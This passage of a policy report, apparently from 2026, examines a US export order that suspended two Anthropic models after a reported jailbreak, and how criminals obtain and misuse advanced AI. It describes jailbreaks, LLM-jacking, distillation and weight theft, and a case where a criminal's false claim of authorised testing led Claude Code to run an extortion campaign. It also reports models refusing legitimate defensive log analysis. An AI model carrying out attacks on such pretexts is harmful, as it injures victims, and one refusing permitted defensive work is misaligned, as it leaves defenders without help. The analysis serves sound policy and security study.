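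On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties unless the company obtained a licence before exporting either model to any foreign country or any "foreign person". That term covers organisations incorporated abroad and, with a few exceptions, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. The order therefore applied to a Canadian bank, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

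Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company did not know its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

#### The government's reasons

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick did not explain the government's concern in his letter, so most of the government's case comes from what officials and their allies said elsewhere.

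*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another official, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This official's argument for delay resembles Toner's case for keeping new models private while defenders prepare.

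Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Some reporting also suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press notes that this account has a single source.

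#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair rules.

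Anthropic published more evidence when the dispute ended. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives had signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

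These tests suggest that the jailbreak gave attackers very little they could not get elsewhere, although Anthropic ran the tests and had a stake in the result. They don't show that a different jailbreak would have been equally harmless. Anthropic thought someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The government could reasonably worry about that, but the same worry applies to any capable model that relies on safeguards, and the government took no action against comparable models.

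#### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice requiring one company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

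The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS regulations also let the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government some factual basis for this concern, but knows of no precedent for using the second power against every foreigner.

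Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the first power as well. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the consultation process the Act requires before officials designate an emerging technology. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export. The user sends a request and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not "release" it. The government could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer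 the source code from it.

Rozenshtein also considers the theory that a dangerous answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop, for example, hacking tools. That theory would support blocking particular answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them, and whether they could was the point in dispute.

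An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If courts accepted the government's legal theory, BIS could demand licences for many other online AI services with foreign customers.

#### The conditions for reversal

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The letter granting permission, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

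On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, citing three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks them or if circumstances change. Spencer Fane points out that the letter does not define what would justify reimposing the requirement and provides no hearing or appeal.

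Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter made Fable 5 refuse more innocent programming requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models and computing power for their research.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. When Anthropic announced the reversal, it was still working with the government to restore international partners' access to that model. None of the three commitments concerned nationality. The government's focus had shifted from which users were foreign to how well the company could prevent misuse.

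#### Did OpenAI face the same limits?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that the administration extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes a less formal arrangement, in which the government asked OpenAI to limit the release and the company agreed to begin with partners the government had approved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also calls it a request. Neither of these two accounts mentions a licence requirement or a ban on foreign users.

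The difference hardly mattered to a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 that week. It matters more for deciding what the government can require, because OpenAI had not yet released the model and could in principle have refused. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. President Trump had set up a voluntary process for sharing models before release by executive order on 2 June, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

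### Nationality as a test

An online service can usually estimate a user's location from their internet address, but not their citizenship. Blocking foreign addresses would still let in a German engineer in Texas, and it would shut out an American on holiday in Berlin. Even a US driving licence would not prove citizenship, because many foreign residents have one.

Foreign users are even harder to block when they reach a model through a business customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company may build a model into its sales software or programming tools, so that employees use it without logging in to Anthropic. To comply, the customer would have to know the nationality of every employee and contractor who could reach the model, and block any automated system that passed on a foreigner's request. Anthropic would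 have to trust that the customer had done this correctly.

If a company had 100 million foreign users, a check that caught 99 per cent of them would still let a million through, and any of them could expose the company to penalties. A company facing that risk and a 90-minute deadline had good reason to shut the service down.

#### Foreign staff

The order also barred some people who build and protect the models. Rozenshtein notes that this could have kept researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. Over time, the order might also make foreign specialists less willing to work in American laboratories.

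Many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the effect of a ban on foreign nationals when they say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born and conclude that a ban locks out most of the engineers. Still, the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees when it first relaxed the order, which suggests that it soon saw the difficulty.

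#### Allies and Americans

The order applied equally to a Canadian hospital and an Iranian intelligence agency. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and generally had no claim under their contracts. Some businesses had to stop mid-task. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their software also lost access, although they were among those best placed to reduce the danger.

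The order did not cover an American criminal living in the United States. If Anthropic had been able to identify exactly which users the order covered, that person could have kept using Fable 5 and the jailbreak, while a British security researcher could not. The order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not apply it selectively.

Transformer argues that officials knew this and used export law to take the model away from everyone. The official's remark about keeping it locked down and the earlier attempt to persuade Anthropic to pause the release both support that reading. But the text of the order did not require a general shutdown, and nobody has published evidence of what Lutnick expected. If Transformer is right, the episode shows that the government can quickly take a hosted model off the market. It is much weaker evidence that a government can keep a model from foreigners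 while its own citizens still use it.

### The response abroad

President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In India, Kohli's *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (2026) came out within two days of the order and called for national AI capacity. Christakis thought the alarm was excessive, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

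#### Did the order prompt rival releases?

The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that all three announcements were responses to Washington.

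The order cannot have caused Z.ai to develop GLM-5.2, because nobody trains and tests a large model overnight. Z.ai had also been publishing model weights since at least 2025. The Rio model must also have been nearly ready. The order could have brought a release forward by a few days, but showing this would require the originally planned release dates, which Graylin and Rosenwasser do not give. The effect on marketing is much clearer, since Sakana's slogan refers directly to export controls.

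Demand for Chinese models was also growing well before June. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy, but the figures suggest that price and quality were already attracting users. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, claims that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Contracts or usage data from before and after the order could test this claim.

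#### Can other countries build their own?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was a US ally. A government may therefore spend a great deal to avoid depending on another state, even if that state never cuts it off.

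Leading AI models are harder to duplicate because they keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced systems multiplies by two to three and a half each year. They think most countries can realistically run models on their own hardware, negotiate guarantees of access and pool resources with neighbours, but cannot keep up with the leaders in training. Open-weight models offer some protection against losing access, though China could restrict future releases just as the United States restricted Fable 5.

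Each such move also weakens the control that prompted it. If a foreign ministry replaces a hosted American model with an open-weight one on its own computers, the US government can no longer cut off its access. The American provider also can no longer see how people are using the model, which may be the more serious loss if some of those users are criminals.

### Choosing users instead of countries

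AI companies already turned away some foreign customers before June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported region. A company can enforce such a ban by checking internet addresses, payment details and ownership records, but users can get around it by routing their traffic through another country or buying access from a reseller.

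These bans have not stopped determined users. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations in 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign by monitoring the group's use of the model. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has also complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models by sending them large numbers of questions. The bans probably do keep out ordinary Chinese companies that obey the terms of service.

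Companies can check the identity of individual users. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some business customers to provide a government identity document before they can build products with its most advanced models. This makes it harder for someone to return after a ban and gives the police a name to investigate. But a person with no criminal record can pass the check and then misuse the model, and a criminal can use somebody else's document. Dissidents and others with legitimate reasons for wanting privacy may stay away.

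Restricted programmes, by contrast, give access only to users the company has chosen. Anthropic first shared Mythos through Project Glasswing in April 2026. Wingrove and Metz report that about 200 firms had access by June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly gives selected users access to cyber abilities that the company restricts for the public.

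Fable 5 adds automated filters that check both users' requests and the model's outputs, and they apply equally to Americans and foreigners. Anthropic also keeps customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks that the filters miss. Filtering lets far more people use the model than Glasswing does, but it depends on the filters working.

| Control | Whom it aims to exclude | Does it cover a criminal at home? | Likely way around it |
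|---|---|---|---|
| Licence based on nationality | All foreign users without a licence | No | Borrowing an American's account |
| Regional ban | Users in, or companies owned from, listed places | No | A server, reseller or front company elsewhere |
| Identity check | People who will not or cannot identify themselves | Partly | Stolen or borrowed documents |
| Restricted programme | Everyone not selected | Yes | A dishonest employee or a stolen login |
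| Filters on requests | Anyone making a dangerous request | Yes | A jailbreak |

All five depend on the provider keeping the weights secret. They work better together, since a filter can catch misuse by a user who passed the identity check, and knowing who the user is makes it easier to act on what the filter finds.

A restricted programme gives the strongest protection against unknown users, and it is easier to run than a nationality test because the company can vet 200 organisations. The letter of 26 June took the same approach by clearing whole organisations, including their foreign staff. But someone has to choose the organisations, and large technology companies are the easiest to trust and the most useful to recruit. When they fix a flaw in a widely used program, the fix reaches every customer who installs the update. A small hospital with its own ageing software benefits less. It cannot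 use the restricted model to examine that software, and an attacker may find a comparable model elsewhere.

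## How can non-state actors get hold of advanced AI?

The easiest way to get access to an advanced AI model is to open an account with the company that runs it. Someone the company has banned can buy another person's account, or download an open-weight model and find the hardware to run it. With more money and skill, a group can train its own model on the answers of a better one. Stealing a developer's secret weights is the hardest route, and private groups are the least likely to manage it alone.

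### Opening or stealing an account

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents case studies of customers the company caught misusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They included criminals, commercial spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and suspected state-sponsored groups. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos apart from one case of distillation. It chose cases that were notable or new, so they are poor evidence of how common misuse is, and it can't report users it failed to notice.

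A gang that opens an account with an AI provider can use the same model as any other customer without buying hardware. But the provider can filter the gang's requests, keep records of them and close the account. Users can sometimes bypass these safeguards, though each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the misuse.

Filters also block some legitimate work. *Kimi K3*, a paper from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reports results from the company's own test of 80 programming tasks, some about security. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13, while the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 10. Moonshot competes with the makers of both models, so independent figures would be more convincing.

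A user who wants to stay anonymous can buy a stolen login. Google's threat researchers found sellers offering logins for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider closes the account, so the buyer loses little more than time.

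Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands payment, took a victim's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one key for roughly three weeks in attacks on other organisations.

A stolen key gets past most checks on nationality or location, because the provider sees an established customer, perhaps an American one. The provider's filters still apply, and access ends when the owner notices the bill and cancels the key. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks intruders are unusually likely to go unnoticed now, because companies are still working out how much AI they will use.

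Hultquist says this kind of theft, known as "LLM-jacking", has grown significantly in 2026. The term also covers intruders who install their own models on a company's cloud servers and run them at its expense. In one case, a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States did this. Criminal gangs gain access to hardware they might not be able to afford. State intelligence services have little need to save money, but they can hide their activity because it appears to come from the victim company.

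### Downloading an open-weight model

A person who runs a downloaded model doesn't need an account with its developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists benefits such as keeping data private, adapting the model to a task and relying on a version that nobody will withdraw. These features are also useful to criminals, and AISI writes that after release the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or recall the model.

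Nobody has complete records of how people use a downloaded model. Much of the public evidence about misuse therefore comes from companies that host models, and it probably understates the use of open ones.

Defenders also use open-weight models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. The refusals came from filters meant to stop attackers. If a government had kept GLM-5.2 out of the United States, the investigation would have been harder.

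#### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. Each model's uncertainty range spans about ten points, so the average lag is more reliable than the gap between any two models.

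AISI measured only hacking ability, in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. They ranged from tasks for someone with a general technical background to tasks for someone with ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on this test as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, but treats the evidence for the longer figure as weaker because it comes from fewer tests.

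The two organisations report different trends. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed to 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025, and an earlier version of Epoch AI's comparison put it at three months. These findings could both be right, because developers can catch up faster in some skills than in others. For instance, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

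Neither lag is guaranteed to hold for the next model. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability it has measured, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match these models.

Open models were also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run of the simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far through the attack, but even a group with a small budget could afford many attempts.

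#### What could Kimi K3 do?

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the full weights on 27 July, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the weights came out and reported their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

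The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and scores points for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws.

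Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest closed models reached step 28.5.

With only ten attempts, one success is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind. But a criminal may not need a reliable model. If the true rate were one in ten, a gang that attacked ten networks like the simulated one would have a 65 per cent chance of breaking all the way into at least one.

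Few real networks are like the one in the test, however. The test gave the model initial access to the network and a route known to work. There were no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The comparison may also make closed models look more useful to criminals than they are. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a user who can't get past a closed model's filters, the gap in usefulness is therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and the open model may be more helpful for some requests.

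Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders in ordinary programming. Moonshot reported that it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, compared with 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap on exploits. A model trained this way might learn little about attacks the other model refuses to write, but the institutes did not test this.

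#### What hardware does it need?

Moonshot stores nearly all of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at about half a byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

1,400 gigabytes / 80 gigabytes = 17.5

The weights alone therefore fill 18 chips, and the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a group would realistically need three servers, or 24 chips. Newer chips such as Nvidia's B300 hold more, at 288 gigabytes each, and Moonshot AI's model page lists a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible.

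Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, reports that Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips to serve the model commercially. A gang with a few users could run it on fewer.

Hardware is not much of an obstacle for a group that can rent it. If each H100 cost $3 an hour, 24 of them would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. The rental company would want payment and perhaps proof of identity, but it would not normally see what the group asked the model. An order of this size would be about 3 per cent of the limit in the November 2026 rule on data centres. Many companies also host open models and sell access to them, so a group would not need to rent hardware, but these companies can keep records.

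A group that cannot rent servers, because it lacks a usable bank account or fears leaving records, would have to buy and run its own, which is harder. Three servers would cost over $800,000 at the price in the Los Angeles smuggling indictment, draw about 30 kilowatts, and need someone who can keep them running. Scher considers a cluster of up to about eight H100s effectively undetectable, and three times that number would still be easy to hide in a commercial building.

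Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, under 4 per cent, to produce each fragment of text, so it needs memory more than computing power. The group could therefore save money by keeping the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper, and waiting longer for answers. That would suit someone with occasional questions better than someone running long automated attacks.

#### Smaller models

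The group could also choose a smaller model. Applying the same half-byte calculation to three models in Epoch AI's data gives a very different picture:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Size of weights | Index score | Closed model with a similar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 235 billion | 118 gigabytes | 145.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | 140.8 | o3-mini, January 2025 |
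| Qwen 3.5 Flash (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 35 billion | 18 gigabytes | 144.9 | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 |

The first would fit on two H100s and the second on one. The third is a hosted version, but a model of its size would fit on an expensive gaming card. By this measure, it was roughly as capable as Anthropic's largest model of six months earlier.

The scores are uncertain by several points, and compressing a model to half a byte per parameter can make it worse unless the developer has trained it for this. The index measures general ability, so a small model could match an old flagship on average and still be much worse at attacks with many dependent steps. But a user who needs fluent text in a foreign language or help with simple code can run a useful model at home, where export controls on chips and accounts have almost no effect.

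States get more out of the same downloaded model than non-state actors do. An intelligence service with its own data centre can run thousands of copies of Kimi K3 at once and retrain it on secret material, while a gang with three rented servers can run only a few tasks at a time and has to adapt the model with whatever data and skill it has.

### Distilling someone else's model

AI companies routinely use distillation, training one model on another's outputs, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission.

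In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain why individual accounts did not stand out.

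In September, Anthropic further accused Moonshot of using 5,380 accounts for over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's, and trained on the exchanges. It allegedly relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

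If this is true, people in China were unknowingly using a model that Anthropic does not offer there. Anthropic thinks one of them was probably a member of the Chinese military. This person had asked whether someone tracked across hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally.

Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories in all. It attributed the largest campaign to operators linked to Alibaba, according to ThePrint, and accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. It also accused MiniMax of using an undisclosed shell company to sell access to American models. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of similar conduct, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

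The Chinese government rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article notes that American companies have themselves trained on pirated books and material taken from websites. It also cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Fortune (2026) treats the February accusations as part of a long-running argument over how to distinguish fraud from normal industry practice.

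The counts of accounts and exchanges come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. Even if the counts are accurate, they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. EconoTimes notes that neither set of accusations measures how important distillation is to Chinese AI. Researchers could estimate the gain by training two copies of a model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and comparing them.

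The accused are all companies with their own researchers and large computers. A gang could use the same method on a small scale, perhaps to teach an open model a particular task, but it would still need an account with the stronger model's provider and would face the provider's filters when collecting answers. It has little reason to do this if a company has already done it and published the result. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all publish weights, so any ability they extract from a hosted American model can reach anyone with enough hardware. Anthropic argues that these copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

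Blocking foreign accounts cannot fully prevent this because, as Tom's Hardware notes, buyers can also get transcripts of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. A provider can look for suspicious patterns in its own traffic, but it cannot monitor private sales of those transcripts.

### Stealing or leaking the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets its full ability and can run it out of the developer's sight. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks possible attackers by the resources they could put into one operation:

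| Level | Type of attacker | People | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional working alone | 1 | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Leading state service, routine operation | 100 | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | Top state service, highest priority | 1,000 | Up to $1 billion | Years |

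RAND defined five matching security levels. A developer at level three could probably stop most attacks by a criminal syndicate but not a serious attempt by a leading intelligence service. RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve level five, and that reaching it would take years and government help.

Its recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access to them and watching for disloyal staff. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves their systems. A file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take about three hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection but 13 days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the developer much more time to notice the copying.

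The best-documented cases are leaks of model weights by people who had permission to hold them. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called Miqu, which the head of the French developer Mistral said was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. Stricter limits on who received the weights might have prevented these leaks, but better border inspections would not have.

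These cases don't rule out that someone has stolen a leading model. An intelligence service that succeeded would keep quiet about it, and the developer might never find out.

Developers have improved their security since RAND's report. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted measures meant to protect its most advanced models from most criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It did not claim that the measures would stop a sophisticated insider or a state that targeted the company specifically.

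Attackers have improved too, partly by using AI. Anthropic says individuals it caught in 2026 ran campaigns against several victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached another company's production systems. OpenAI was running those models with reduced safeguards. Neither example involved a leading developer's secret weights, but if AI can replace some of the people in RAND's table, a gang may be able to attempt operations that RAND expected only from a state.

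States would still have advantages that a gang could not get from a model. A state can place an agent inside a company and wait years for the agent to be promoted. It can tamper with equipment before delivery, or threaten an employee's relatives at home. It can run the stolen model in its own data centres. A gang might bribe an employee, but it would then need hardware to run a model that could be as large as Kimi K3. The gang would probably find customer data easier to steal and sell.

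A gang also gains less from stealing a model if open models catch up quickly. If they match the stolen model within four to seven months, the gang has taken on the risk and expense for only a short head start. It gains more from theft where open models are further behind, such as in completing the exploits that Kimi K3 could not finish. A state may want the weights even if the advantage lasts only a few months, because it could use them in attacks or to learn what its rival's models can do.

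## What have criminals and armed groups done with AI so far?

Criminals have used AI models to break into computer networks, sort stolen data and deceive people online, and some have done alone what used to take a team. There is less evidence about armed groups. At least one weapons cell has used a model to write guidance software, and extremists have made propaganda with AI tools. Nobody has published evidence that a non-state group has produced a biological weapon with a model's help.

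Most of the detailed cases come from AI companies that investigated their own customers. Other evidence comes from court papers, police statements and one large laboratory trial.

### Crime

#### One extortionist, 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-known criminal case. A criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model write and run programs, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The organisations included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

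Claude carried out much of the attack itself. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then used the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim might pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as ransomware gangs usually do. The criminal got Claude to help by giving it standing instructions that falsely claimed the work was authorised security testing.

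Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid, how much the criminal could have done without Claude, or where the criminal was. The ransom notes and instructions it published are simulated, so outsiders cannot examine the originals. One simulated file asks for replies in Russian, but Russian speakers live in many countries. A ban on foreign users would have helped only if the criminal was abroad and could not borrow or steal a domestic account. Monitoring account activity could work wherever the user is, though in this case Anthropic stepped in after the break-ins had begun.

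Anthropic also caught a criminal with only basic coding skills selling AI-generated ransomware. The buyers did not need an AI account, so no control on access to the model would have applied to them.

#### Faster thefts in 2026

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who stole companies' AI keys also worked quickly. Anthropic reports that one of them used a single stolen developer token, which works like a password for software, to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

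ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so the thefts alone do not show how much AI helped. The speed of the attacks is better evidence, but Anthropic gives no comparable timings for the group's earlier attacks.

A French-speaking activist offers a clearer example of one person doing a team's work. In spring 2026 the attacker targeted 42 European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got inside at least 14. One theft yielded about 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions. The attacker then built a search engine on the dark web where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

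The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and got into at least four websites through it. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic writes that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. Both statements can be true because the general type of attack was familiar. Still, a website owner cannot install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported.

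The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The keys' owners could have kept them out of public code and capped spending on them, but a nationality check would not have helped.

#### Fraud

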